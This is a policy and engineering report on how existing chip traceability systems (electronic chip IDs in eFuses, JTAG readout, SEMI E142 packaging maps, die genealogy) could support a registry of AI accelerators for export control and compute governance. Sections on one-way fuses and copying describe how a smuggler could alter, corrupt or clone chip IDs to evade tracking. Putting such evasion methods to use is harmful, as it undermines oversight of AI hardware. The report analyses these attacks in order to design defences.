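# Existing semiconductor traceability and anti-counterfeiting systems as a basis for an AI chip registry

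## How an AI chip reaches its owner, and what a registry would need

An AI chip registry is a proposed official list of individual AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Each entry would give one chip's identity, current holder and location, and a government or an international body could query the list and check it against the hardware. The idea appeals to people who enforce export controls, because the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China and some other countries since 2022, and smugglers keep getting around the rules. It also appeals to people who think about international agreements on AI, because each party would want to know how much computing hardware the others have.

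An AI chip registry could build on existing systems. Chip makers already give many of their products an individual number, packaging contractors record which piece of silicon went into which part, and United States defence rules aim to keep counterfeits out of military equipment. Companies and governments set these systems up to trace manufacturing faults and catch counterfeits, which mostly requires establishing where a part came from and that it is genuine. A registry would also have to show who holds each chip now.

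### From the wafer to the data centre

NVIDIA is the largest seller of AI accelerators. It relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing (NVIDIA, *2026 Annual Report*, 2026), so an accelerator passes through several firms before NVIDIA sells it. It often passes through several more afterwards. Private contracts determine when ownership passes from one firm to the next, and their terms vary.

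The accelerator begins at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. NVIDIA's foundries include TSMC and Samsung. The foundry makes many copies of the design, called dies, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Wafers go through the plant in batches called wafer lots, usually of up to 25 wafers, and each lot has a single lot number. The foundry usually owns the wafers while it works on them, and its production software logs which machines processed each lot and when.

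The next step is wafer test, in which a machine presses fine probes onto each die, runs electrical tests and sorts the good dies from the bad. Many manufacturers also write a permanent number, the electronic chip ID, into each die at this stage. The foundry or a test contractor does the work, and the designer receives the results for each die. The designer usually takes ownership of the silicon around this point.

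A packaging house, or OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) contractor, then cuts the wafer apart and mounts the good dies in packages. A package is the sealed unit with electrical contacts that most people call a chip. In an AI accelerator, it holds one or more compute dies with stacks of memory beside them. NVIDIA buys that memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, so a single package contains silicon from more than one production line, each with its own numbering. The designer usually still owns the parts during this work. The packaging house keeps the record of which dies went into which package.

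Contract manufacturers mount the package on a circuit board with its power components to make a module, the unit a technician can pull out and replace. NVIDIA names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package its final products. Each module gets a serial number, which the manufacturer and NVIDIA both keep on record. Server makers usually buy the modules from NVIDIA, which then no longer owns them. They fit several modules, often eight, into a server, the complete computer that goes into a rack. The server maker's build record links the modules' serial numbers to the server's.

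From here the route depends on the customer. A large cloud company may buy directly from the server maker. Other accelerators go through a distributor, which buys in bulk, and then a reseller, which sells to the final customer. Both own the server for a while and keep invoices and shipping papers, which name the next buyer but may not list serial numbers. The data centre that receives the server keeps an inventory of its equipment. The equipment's owner may not be its user, because cloud companies rent out much of their hardware. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that every sale along this route is an opportunity for smuggling.

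Chip records are detailed inside the factories but sparse after the first sale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress as saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Even the factory records are split between firms, each mostly holding its own part of a chip's history. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports on a January 2026 workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held with chip makers, cloud companies and car makers. Participants broadly agreed that no company could solve chip tracing on its own, and few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one.

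### Traceability, provenance, authentication and registry

Traceability is the ability to follow a part forward or back through recorded steps of manufacture and sale. *Supply Chain Traceability*, a NIST draft by Pease, Wallace and colleagues (2025), builds it from linked records of five kinds of event: making a part, assembling it into something larger, shipping it, receiving it and putting it to use. The final version, *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease and colleagues, September 2026), links the records cryptographically, without a central repository.

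Provenance is the documented history that such tracing produces, covering a part's origin and its chain of holders. NIST's online glossary defines provenance slightly more broadly, to include location and any changes to the part. Authentication is a check that a part matches its label or its maker's description. A registry is a maintained list of individual chips and their current holders, which an authority can query and check.

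Suppose that a firm in Malaysia buys a new server with eight accelerators and that the server changes hands twice in the following year. An engineer who tests one of the accelerators and confirms that it is the model on the label has authenticated it. If the maker can look up its number and find the wafer lot, the packaging house and the server it went into, the accelerator is traceable back to the factory. The sale papers, if all three owners kept them, document its provenance. An inspector would still need a registry to find out who should have the accelerator today. If the registry still lists the Malaysian firm, either two sales went unreported or something worse happened, such as theft. The inspector can also use the registry to look up which chips should be in a particular building, which testing cannot show.

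### Counterfeit chips and diverted chips

Most of the existing machinery for checking chips exists because of counterfeits. The engineering literature uses the word broadly. Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, count as counterfeit any unauthorised copy, any part that departs from the original maker's design or performance standards, any part from an unauthorised producer, any defective or used part that someone sells as working or new, and any part with false markings or papers. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, sort these into seven types:

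- A recycled part comes out of old equipment, and someone cleans it up and sells it as new.
- A remarked part has a false label, often for a higher grade, because someone has removed or covered the original marking.
- An overproduced part comes from the real production line, but the foundry or packaging house made it outside its contract and sold it on the side.
- A rejected part failed its tests, and someone sold it anyway.
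- A cloned part is a copy that a counterfeiter makes from a stolen or reverse-engineered design.
- A tampered part contains a deliberate alteration, such as a back door or a circuit that makes it fail at a chosen moment.
- A falsely documented part comes with forged certificates or test reports, or with genuine papers that belong to a different lot.

Recycled and re-marked parts made up more than 80% of reported incidents in the 2014 survey, which is why so many of the standard tests look for signs of wear and re-labelling. The figure covers electronic parts of all kinds and predates the boom in AI accelerators, so it is a poor guide to which fakes an accelerator buyer would encounter.

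Overproduced chips matter more for a registry than their share of incidents suggests, because they can be physically indistinguishable from legitimate ones. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) presents a method for telling genuine memory chips from fakes by their electrical behaviour. The method can detect recycled, remarked and cloned chips, but it may miss overproduced and falsely documented ones, since these usually come from the same design and factory as genuine chips. Overproduced chips are still a risk to buyers because, as *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) notes, a foundry that sells on the black market has no obligation to validate its chips fully. In 2013, Guin and colleagues described a remedy in which the designer stores the ID of every legitimate chip in a secure database.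 A chip whose ID is missing from the database is probably overproduced.

Diversion is a separate offence, in which someone moves a genuine chip to a user or country for which it was not authorised. A buyer who tests the chip will find that it is authentic, and it may well have a valid warranty. Smugglers do forge papers, but they do so to hide what a box contains or who the customer is. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects press reports in which Chinese sellers describe buying through shell companies abroad and labelling shipments as tea or toys.

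Buyers also have more reason to report counterfeiting than diversion. The buyer of a counterfeit is usually its victim, and so has a strong incentive to test the part and report the seller. In a diversion, the final buyer and the seller are often both willing participants, so neither wants the authorities to find out. A system that works well because cheated customers use it may therefore do very little against smuggling.

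Estimates of the scale are rough for the same reason. CNAS extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Trade statistics offer a partial check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap that large is hard to explain innocently, but because it is a difference between totals, it can't be traced to a particular server or the firm that passed it on. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and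 corporate data to identify how restricted NVIDIA chips still reach China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

### Six functions of a registry

Published proposals differ on who should run a registry and how many chips it should cover, but they overlap a good deal on what it would have to do. Their requirements can be grouped into six functions.

1. Every chip needs a unique identifier. An invoice for 2,000 accelerators of a given model is no help to an inspector who has found 50 of them in the wrong country, because any 50 look like any other 50. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests adding a physical identifier to each AI chip during production.

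2. The identifier has to be bound to the silicon, so that it is hard to move or copy. Otherwise an owner could sell an accelerator to a smuggler and keep a cheaper board with the same number to show to inspectors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats the best way of doing this at a reasonable cost as an open question.

3. The registry needs a complete list of chips made. Inspectors can miss a chip only if they know that it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would therefore start registration at the point of manufacture, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the result to the accounting that states do for nuclear material. The small number of advanced factories helps: the latter paper counts fewer than two dozen for chips below 14 nanometres, as of 2023. It would be very hard to build a secret factory for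 untracked "ghost chips", but that is no protection against extra wafers from a known one, so someone has to compare the list with the foundry's actual output.

4. The entry must give the chip's holder and place, and someone must update it at each transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners register their chips and locations with a central regulator, and every sale would require a new entry. It makes sense for the buyer to confirm the transfer as well as the seller, since a seller acting alone could report a sale that never took place. Reaching every resale is also a legal problem. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a US version of the idea, found no American precedent for making two foreign companies report a transfer between themselves.

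5. Someone outside the company has to check the entries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes routine audits of large data centres by certified third parties. The need follows from the incentives in a diversion, where seller and buyer may both prefer a false entry. One inspection along the way is not enough. A US licence of February 2026 lets NVIDIA ship small amounts of its H200 accelerator to specific customers in China if the chips first go through an inspection in the United States, and that leaves open where they will be a year later.

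6. The registry has to record changes of status such as repair, scrapping and loss. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists decommissioning beside possession and transfer among the things that owners would have to report. Repairs are the more frequent nuisance: a technician who swaps a failed module for a new one has changed which accelerator sits in that server, and the old one may come back from the workshop and go to a different customer. Scrapping needs some proof, because an owner who can write off accelerators without it has an easy way to sell them.

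## The electronic chip ID written at wafer test

The electronic chip ID (ECID) normally records a die's wafer lot, its wafer within that lot, and its column and row on the wafer. Two dies from the same factory can't share all four, so each gets a different number without anyone having to assign one.

Manufacturers mainly wanted such a number to trace faults. Suppose a customer returns 30 failed chips, and the IDs show that 25 of them came from near the edge of wafers from two lots. The engineers then know where to look first. *Sidense and Intellitech collaborate on electronic chip IDs*, a trade report by Law on a joint product of two chip-technology firms, describes this kind of tracking as essential for linking failures in finished systems back to the wafer. For a registry, the number would have to stay with the die for years, even though the chip's owners may want to change it, and an inspector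 would have to be able to read it.

### Writing the number

The test equipment first identifies the wafer, typically from an identifier that the foundry scribed on it with a laser. It then moves the wafer to bring one die under the probes, and the wafer's position gives the die's column and row. While the probes are in place for the electrical tests, the test program encodes the lot, wafer and die position as a string of bits and writes it into the die.

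The bits usually go into eFuses. An eFuse is a tiny conducting link that the tester can permanently damage with enough current, raising its resistance. A circuit on the die reads an intact link as 0 and a blown one as 1. Every fuse on a new die starts at 0, as CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* specifies for chips that contain Caliptra, an open-source security block. Some manufacturers instead use antifuses, which start as insulators and become conductors when a high voltage breaks them down. Neither change can be reversed electrically. Intel and TSMC, the foundry that makes most of today's AI accelerators, were already making metal eFuses by 2015, when Gibb examined examples from both in *A Look at Metal eFuses*.

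Next, the tester reads the number back to check that the right fuses have blown, and logs it with the die's test results. A chip executive explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that logging the two together lets the manufacturer trace any chip to its wafer and its exact position on that wafer.

These logs could also help with a registry's third function, keeping a complete list of the chips made. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes using wafer test records, which show how the tester sorted each die, to find missing dies when a rogue employee has shipped defective ones. The method covers only dies that went through the official tester, so the foundry's output would still need a separate check to catch wafers tested elsewhere.

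Programming often continues after wafer test. According to Semiconductor Engineering, manufacturers add more bits when they test the finished package, and a typical ECID also includes the version of the test program. Manufacturers leave some fuses blank for the customer to program. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* describes how companies that build devices around its Tegra processors can burn their own keys into the fuses at the factory, using encryption because the factory may not be secure. The circuit that blows fuses on such chips still works after they leave the manufacturer, which helps customers but also helps anyone who wants to tamper with the chips.

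### Fitting a die's origin into 57 bits

Several manufacturers publish what their chip IDs contain. Microchip does so in *Signature Row*, a page from the manual for one of its microcontrollers (small processors for appliances, cars and similar products). Each device has a serial number made up of the production lot number, the wafer number and the die's coordinates on the wafer. Software on the chip and external programming tools can read this number but cannot write or erase it.

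Microchip doesn't give the size of each field there, but it is easy to work out what a typical ID would need:

- A lot code of six characters, each a letter or a digit, takes 36 bits, because 36 possible characters fit into 6 bits.
- The wafer number takes 5 bits, which allow 32 values, enough for a full lot.
- The column and the row take 8 bits each, which allow 256 values for each.

The total is 57 bits, which is close to the length of published layouts. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that the company programs during the first test of the device. *Surveying MCU unique ID capabilities* (flit, 2020) compares the IDs of many microcontrollers and picks an NXP chip as representative. For NVIDIA, the most detailed layout is in the source code of U-Boot, an open-source program that starts up many embedded devices. The code covers several generations of Tegra, NVIDIA's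 processor family for mobile and embedded products.

| Chip | Lot | Wafer | Column and row | Other | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 36 | 5 | 8 + 8 | none | 57 |
| Texas Instruments microcontroller | 24 | 6 | 8 + 8 | 18 reserved | 64 |
| NXP i.MX RT1064 | 43 | 5 | 8 + 8 | none | 64 |
| NVIDIA Tegra | 26 | 6 | 9 + 9 | 14 for chip type, vendor and factory | 64 |

NVIDIA's lot field is smaller than the one in the worked example because its lot codes have five characters and the software compresses them. The fuses store each character in 6 bits, for a total of 30 bits. The software converts the whole code into a single number, which fits in 26 bits because there are only about 60 million possible five-character codes.

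A large AI accelerator hardly needs the position fields. The usual estimate for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. The compute die in NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 mm². On a standard 300 mm wafer the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. Six bits would be enough to number them, whereas two 8-bit coordinates can distinguish 65,536 positions. The wide fields make sense for a manufacturer that wants one format for all its products, because dies little more than a millimetre across can fill most of a 256-by-256 grid.

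Capacity is therefore no obstacle to a registry. A full lot of 25 wafers holds about 1,575 dies of this size before the tester rejects any, so a million accelerators with one compute die each would use fewer than a thousand lot codes at reasonable yields. According to flit, a 64-bit ID is only certain to be unique within one vendor or device family, so a registry covering several vendors would have to store the vendor's name with each ID.

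### Reading the number through the test port

Manufacturers were using electronic chip IDs before there was a common way to read them. The engineering association IEEE (2013) added a common method for reading them to standard 1149.1, usually called JTAG after the Joint Test Action Group, which drafted the standard in the 1980s. The standard defines a test port on the chip with four or five pins. The port was originally designed to let factories check the connections between chips on a finished circuit board, and it also gives access to test circuits inside each chip.

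The port handles one bit at a time. One pin carries a clock signal, a second steers the port from one state to the next, a third takes data in and a fourth sends data out. (The optional fifth pin resets the port.) To read an ECID, an inspector connects an adapter to these pins on a powered board and proceeds as follows:

1. The adapter steers the port into the state in which it accepts an instruction.
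2. It sends in the code for an instruction called ECIDCODE, one bit per tick of the clock.
3. The instruction connects the chip's ECID register, a row of storage cells, between the data input and the data output.
4. The chip copies its ID into the register.
5. The adapter keeps the clock running, and the ID comes out one bit per tick. A 57-bit ID takes 57 ticks.

An older instruction, IDCODE, returns the manufacturer, part number and version. These are the same for every chip of a given type, so an inspector could use them to confirm that a chip is the right model but not to identify the individual chip.

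Both the standard and its ECIDCODE instruction are optional, so a chip can comply with the 2013 edition without having an ECID register. To read an ID, an inspector also has to know the instruction's code and the order of the fields. Under the standard, the manufacturer should provide both in a machine-readable description file. Without that file, the ID may come out as bits that nobody outside the company can interpret. An inspector could still use them to tell chips apart if someone had recorded the same bits earlier.

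The working group for the 2013 edition had counterfeits in mind. In an IEEE-USA InSight article from the time of the release, its chair, C.J. Clark, explained that a manufacturer could add to the ECID the highest speed and temperature for which the chip had qualified. A buyer could then compare the stored grade with the markings on the package, using tools that cost less than $250. Clark expected this to virtually eliminate re-marking. He also ran Intellitech, which sells test technology based on the standard, but his basic reasoning is sound because sanding off a label doesn't change the fuses.

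Clark also proposed a way to deal with theft that is closer to what a registry does. If a company knows the ECIDs in a shipment and somebody steals it, the police can later check a suspicious chip against the list, much as they check the serial numbers of banknotes. Making the list is the difficult part, because the tester's log shows which dies exist, but neither it nor the ECID shows which box each die went into. Somebody has to record that separately.

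### Changing a number in one-way fuses

An eFuse can go from 0 to 1 but not back. Someone can therefore change ID A into ID B only if every bit that is 1 in A is also 1 in B. Wafer number 5 is 00101 in binary and wafer number 7 is 00111, so blowing one more fuse turns a 5 into a 7. Turning the 7 into an 8, which is 01000, would require repairing three fuses.

The chance that one random 57-bit ID can be changed into another is about 8 in 100 million. Each bit has four equally likely combinations of old and new value, and only the change from 1 to 0 is impossible, so the chance is 3/4 for each bit and (3/4)^57 for all 57.

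That figure understates the risk because it applies to a smuggler who needs one particular ID, and a smuggler may accept any valid one. With a list of a million valid random IDs, a smuggler could change the ID of about one chip in 28 to match one on the list.

Real IDs are also far from random. Accelerators from the same lot have the same 36 lot bits. An H100-sized die has column and row numbers below 16 if the count starts near zero, so the top four bits of each coordinate are always 0. This leaves only 13 bits that vary, five for the wafer and four for each coordinate. If those 13 are treated as random, one chip's ID can be changed into another's with probability (3/4)^13, or about 1 in 42. For two chips from the same wafer, the chance is about 1 in 10. On average, an accelerator's ID could be changed into some 30 or 40 of the roughly 1,575 IDs in its lot. Some of those may belong to chips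 that went to a different customer, in which case investigators who trusted the ID would question the wrong buyer.

A smuggler who only wants to hide a chip's origin could more easily corrupt its ID. Cankaya points out in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an attacker with electrical access could do this by blowing additional fuses. The corrupted ID would match no record, which is suspicious but doesn't reveal who sold the chip. If the attacker blew only a few fuses, investigators could still search for valid IDs that might have turned into the damaged one, but blowing all 57 would make the ID useless for tracing the chip.

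All of these attacks require a working programming circuit. The manufacturer can disable it with a lock bit, an extra fuse that, once blown, blocks further writing to the ID. Nobody can undo the lock electrically. In the product that Law describes, the tester writes the ID fields and locks them in this way, and they remain readable through the test port.

A constant-weight code, in which every valid ID has the same number of 1s, is a useful second defence in case the lock fails or the manufacturer left it out. Blowing another fuse adds a 1 and makes the ID invalid, so one valid ID can't be turned into another. Four extra fuses are enough to encode a 57-bit ID this way, because there are about 2.3 × 10^17 ways to place exactly 30 ones among 61 bits, which is more than the 1.4 × 10^17 values of an ordinary 57-bit number. Unlike a lock bit, the code can't stop someone from blowing more fuses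 to make an ID invalid.

Law's product also has an optional field for a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint calculated from the rest of the ID, as another check. Law presents the hash as a guarantee that nobody has altered the data, which is very nearly true in one-way memory, where bits can change in only one direction. A changed ID needs a completely different hash, and the chance that the old hash can be turned into the new one through permitted bit changes alone is about 1 in 10^32. The hash does not protect a die with blank fuses, because anyone who writes the first ID can calculate the matching hash.

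Cankaya describes the remaining attack, in which someone removes the package, exposes the silicon and rebuilds the circuit with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that cuts and deposits material at a microscopic scale. Doing this to thousands of accelerators would be slow and would destroy some of them. Cankaya expects that laboratories could find traces of the acids used, but found no published work demonstrating this for tampering. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019), a paper on identifying memory chips, describes ECIDs as susceptible to tampering. This is a fair warning about fuses that the manufacturer left unlocked, but it seems too pessimistic about locked ones.

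### Copying a number

Locks and codes make an ID hard to alter, but they don't prevent copying. An ECID is meant to be read, so it is not secret, and anyone who has read it can put the same number into something else. A dishonest employee at a test contractor could write one ID into two dies. A dishonest owner could sell an accelerator and show inspectors a cheaper board with a programmable chip that returns the accelerator's ID whenever an adapter reads it. Neither scheme would change the fuses in the original chip.

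*Quantifiable Assurance* (2022), a paper on measuring the security of chips and the systems around them, says that ECIDs help to detect re-marked chips but that other methods are better for clones. The usual alternative is a physically unclonable function, which derives an ID from tiny random differences between dies that a manufacturer can't reproduce on purpose. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* describes one. By 2026 Semiconductor Engineering considered ECIDs no longer adequate for chip security or for a trusted supply chain. The weakness is real, although several of the people it interviewed sell alternatives.

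Two chips with the same electronic chip ID (ECID) can't both be genuine, so a duplicate is strong evidence of fraud. But inspectors have to read both chips to notice, and a smuggler will try to let them see only one. The ECID is better suited to helping police trace where a seized chip came from. Whoever had the chip last may have damaged the ID, but had little reason to prepare a convincing copy of another chip's number.

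### What is public about AI accelerators

NVIDIA has published a good deal about the IDs in its smaller chips. One source is the Tegra code in U-Boot. Another is an NVIDIA driver in the Linux kernel that lists separate fuses for the vendor, factory, lot, wafer, column and row. NVIDIA's *System ECID Information*, part of the documentation for its DRIVE car computers, describes a 512-bit ECID that holds information from the manufacturer. Software can read it only if the system's configuration permits.

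Less is public about the data-centre accelerators that a registry would cover. The manual for nvidia-smi, the command-line tool operators use to monitor NVIDIA GPUs, lists a board serial number and, for each GPU, a "UUID" that appears on no physical label and a 64-bit "Per Device Identifier" that NVIDIA guarantees to be unique. The manual doesn't connect the UUID or the Per Device Identifier to a lot, a wafer or a position on the wafer. The Per Device Identifier is the same length as the Tegra ID, but this is only weak evidence that they have a similar structure, because 64 bits is a common length.

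There is better evidence that the H100 contains fuses with a different pattern in every chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied the H100's security features in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using NVIDIA's patents and their own observations of the software because much of the design is secret. They report that NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each chip's fuses during manufacturing, and that only one security processor inside the GPU can access it. The key allows an H100 to prove its identity to a remote computer, and it is much harder to copy than an ECID because no outsider can read it. Since NVIDIA already burns a different key into each die, it would have little reason to leave out an ordinary manufacturing ID, though this is an inference.

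Cankaya makes the same inference for every AI chip from TSMC and, on that basis, proposes that TSMC publish a fingerprint of its records. Cankaya argues that chip IDs have been standard practice for over a decade and that a foundry needs them to track its own production. This argument is persuasive, but it is based on general industry practice, not on TSMC's documents.

The argument that AMD's and Google's accelerators, which TSMC also manufactures, have an ECID is based on this general practice. IEEE-USA InSight lists AMD, but not Google, among the companies in the group that voted on the 2013 standard. AMD's membership shows an interest in the subject, but not that its accelerators have the optional ECID register.

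An outsider may be unable to read a chip's ECID. Chip makers have good reason to restrict the test port before they sell a chip, since the port can also give access to sensitive circuits. In chips that follow the CHIPS Alliance guide, the tester has to unlock the test functions through JTAG before wafer test can begin, and the chip later moves into a separate production state. The ID can stay readable even if the port is restricted, because the firewall in Law's product lets the designer choose which locations can be read in the field. If the designer blocks the ID's location, a $250 adapter can't read it.

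Without the maker's cooperation, a laboratory could try to open the package and read the ID by looking at the fuses. Fucili's patent application *Die Identification by Optically Reading Selectively Blowable Fuse Elements* (2019) describes an ID made of fuses designed to be visible to optical inspection. But an accelerator's fuses may lie under layers of metal, and Law reports that the antifuses in the Sidense design have no physically detectable state. Opening the package would also probably ruin the accelerator, so this might be worth trying on a few seized chips but not in a routine inspection. If a government wanted inspectors to use ECIDs, it would do better to require chip makers to keep the number readable and publish its format.

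## Records that follow a die through packaging

Packaging houses can identify a die without reading anything from it. Their machines log where each die sat on its wafer and where it went next, so the die stays traceable even if it has no electronic chip ID (ECID), or has one that outsiders can't read. The same logs show which dies ended up together in one product. That matters for an AI chip registry because a modern accelerator contains about a hundred dies but should have only one entry.

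### From a place on the wafer to a place in a package

Dies of the same design look identical, so once a saw has cut the wafer apart, only a die's position tells it from its neighbours. UTAC (2023), a packaging house, describes how it keeps track. With some details from Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability*, the usual sequence is:

1. The wafer test system saves a map of the wafer, with a grade for each die, under the wafer's ID.
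2. Workers mount the wafer on a film stretched across a frame, which holds the dies in place during and after the cut.
3. A machine called a die bonder picks up the good dies one by one and places them on a strip, a carrier on which the packaging house builds many packages side by side. Each strip has its own laser-engraved ID.
4. The packaging house's servers store the link between each die's old position and its new one.
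5. Later machines read the strip's ID and log what they do at each position.

Siemens' *Single device tracking* (2026) describes tracking a die by its position, for example as it moves from (x, y) on wafer 123 to (p, q) on strip ABC. The alternative is to put a serial number on every device, but Siemens, which sells factory software, points out that a small device may have no room for one and that every machine on the line would need a reader. Tracking by position avoids both problems. However, if one machine fails to log a move, nobody can work out afterwards which die went where, unless the dies also have ECIDs.

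### The maps that SEMI E142 defines

The common format for these records is E142, a standard from SEMI (2005), the trade association for the chip manufacturing industry. It covers "substrates", meaning anything that holds devices in a regular layout, such as a wafer, frame, strip or tray. The map of a substrate is a two-dimensional grid stored in XML, a structured text format that different companies' software can read. According to PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142*, a machine can download a map from the factory's central computer before starting work and upload a new one afterwards.

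Each file names the substrate and gives its orientation, the corner where counting starts and the direction in which the numbers increase. It can then hold several kinds of map, which Critical Manufacturing's *CM SEMI E142 Schema* lists in line with the February 2025 edition:

- A bin code map has the test grade of the device at each position.
- A device ID map has each device's identifier, if there is one.
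- A transfer map has the place each device came from.
- A device data map has other information about each device.

SEMI extended the standard in 2020 to cover the raw materials and process conditions for each device, such as the batch of adhesive under a die.

An engineer traces a die that has no ECID by looking up one map after another. The transfer map for strip ABC might show that the die at column 1, row 3 came from column 4, row 2 of wafer 123. The bin code map for wafer 123 then gives that die's test grade. Altium's *Thought Leader Article, Dave Huntley, PDF Solutions* reports that this method let customers match wafer test results with final test results die by die, instead of only lot by lot as before.

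Die coordinates have to use the same convention at every step, and often they don't. Sun (2026), in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142*, explains that the coordinates in wafer test data depend on the test machine and its program, and probably don't match the E142 system that assembly machines use. On a wafer with nine rows numbered from 0 to 8, a die in row 2 counting from the bottom is in row 6 counting from the top. If the test and assembly data use different conventions and nobody converts them, the packaging record will point to the wrong die, although every entry looks valid. An inspector who compared that record with the ECID in the chip could mistake the error for fraud. SEMI's task force has drafted an addition to E142 for converting between coordinate systems, and planned to ballot it in August and September 2026.

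Using E142 also doesn't guarantee that a factory keeps the history. Critical Manufacturing sells factory software that supports the standard. The software stores device traceability data by default, but according to the company's *Substrate Map* guide, a factory can turn this off to save space. A government that wanted to rely on these records would have to specify what factories must keep and for how long.

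### SEMI T23 and the code on the package

E142 is mostly used inside a factory. SEMI's T23 standard (2019) is for tracing single devices between companies. It sets minimum requirements for giving a device an identifier that suppliers and customers can use to refer to it. The identifier can be an ECID or a code printed on the package, and the standard also allows for older systems.

Huntley, who works for PDF Solutions and chaired SEMI's task forces for both standards, said shortly before T23's publication that it was developed because customers wanted something they could cite in a purchase order. The supplier would mark each device with a unique ID, and the customer would reject any device whose ID was unreadable or didn't match the shipping information. The ID should reveal nothing about the device, including its type and lot number. A customer who needed to know more would ask the supplier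 for a manufacturing report under a confidentiality agreement.

An ordinary ECID doesn't fit this idea well, because it contains the lot number. A random number that only the manufacturer can look up would fit better. It would also suit a registry, because chip makers could hand over a list of these numbers without revealing how many wafers they had started or how many dies had failed. But a government would still need a law or a licence condition to obtain the manufacturing reports, because it is not usually a party to the confidentiality agreements.

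The printed code is usually a two-dimensional barcode. UTAC applies it by laser while the packages are still attached to the strip and their positions are known, so the code then replaces position as the way to find a package's record. *Adding Value with Unit Level Traceability (ULT) in Automotive Packaging* (Sattu, 2020) reports that Amkor, another packaging house, can use the code to retrieve the wafer's ID, the die's coordinates, the strip and the equipment that handled the package at each step. Parts without a code can be laborious to trace. *DTT* (Custodio, dela Fuente and Abug, 2025) reports that operators at the chip maker Ampleon had to type in a record for each such device during testing, which was impractical at high volumes.

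Unlike an ECID, a printed code is usually still readable when the chip is dead. But it protects much less well against fraud, because anyone can copy it with a camera and a laser marker or remove it with sandpaper. It may also be hard to reach. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator has a layer of liquid metal between the package's lid and the cold plate that cools it. An inspector would have to take the cooling apart to read a code on that lid.

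### One accelerator with 106 dies

A full genealogy record would list every die in a product. For Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA describes two compute dies from TSMC and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each 12 memory dies high. A correction note on the same page mentions 12 stacks, but NVIDIA gives the total width of the memory connection as 8,192 bits, which matches eight stacks with 1,024-bit connections. The 12 in the note is probably the height of each stack.

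NVIDIA doesn't mention the base die, a separate die at the bottom of every HBM stack that connects it to the rest of the package. Including these, the count is:

2 compute dies + 8 × (12 memory dies + 1 base die) = 106 dies

This count leaves out any silicon in the layer that links the compute dies to the memory. Rubin, which NVIDIA now has in full production, has slightly more dies. NVIDIA says it has two compute dies and 12-high memory stacks. Chu and colleagues count eight stacks and describe two additional chiplets (small dies) for communication with other chips, which would bring the total to 108.

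NVIDIA doesn't publish its genealogy records. If it follows normal industry practice, several companies hold the record for a Blackwell Ultra between them:

| Part of the record | What it contains | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | Lot, wafer, position and process history of 2 dies | TSMC |
| Wafer test | Test results and any ECIDs for the same 2 dies | Test contractor and NVIDIA |
| Memory stacks | Origin of 104 dies and their place in each stack | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
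| Package assembly | Which 2 compute dies and 8 stacks went where | Packaging house |
| Final test | Results for the finished package, with its ID | Test contractor and NVIDIA |

The memory supplier can vary between units. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* found Micron's memory in a Blackwell Ultra accelerator, though SK Hynix and Samsung had previously dominated the market. TSMC may well also do the packaging. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*, which is not a strong source, reports that Rubin uses TSMC's own packaging process.

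Suppose one of these accelerators fails and NVIDIA wants to know why. It looks up the package's ID and finds ten components in the assembly record. The entries for the two compute dies identify each die's wafer lot, wafer and position on the wafer, which TSMC can match with its process history. The entries for the memory give only the ID of each stack, so NVIDIA has to ask the memory maker about the 13 dies inside. Huntley describes a similar arrangement, in which the foundries report directly to the chip's designer because the designer may not want the packaging house to know what each die does.

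What goes missing when a company refuses to share depends on the company:

- Without the memory maker's records, 104 of the 106 dies have no known origin. NVIDIA would struggle to trace a memory fault, but a registry would hardly notice, because it can identify an accelerator by its compute dies.
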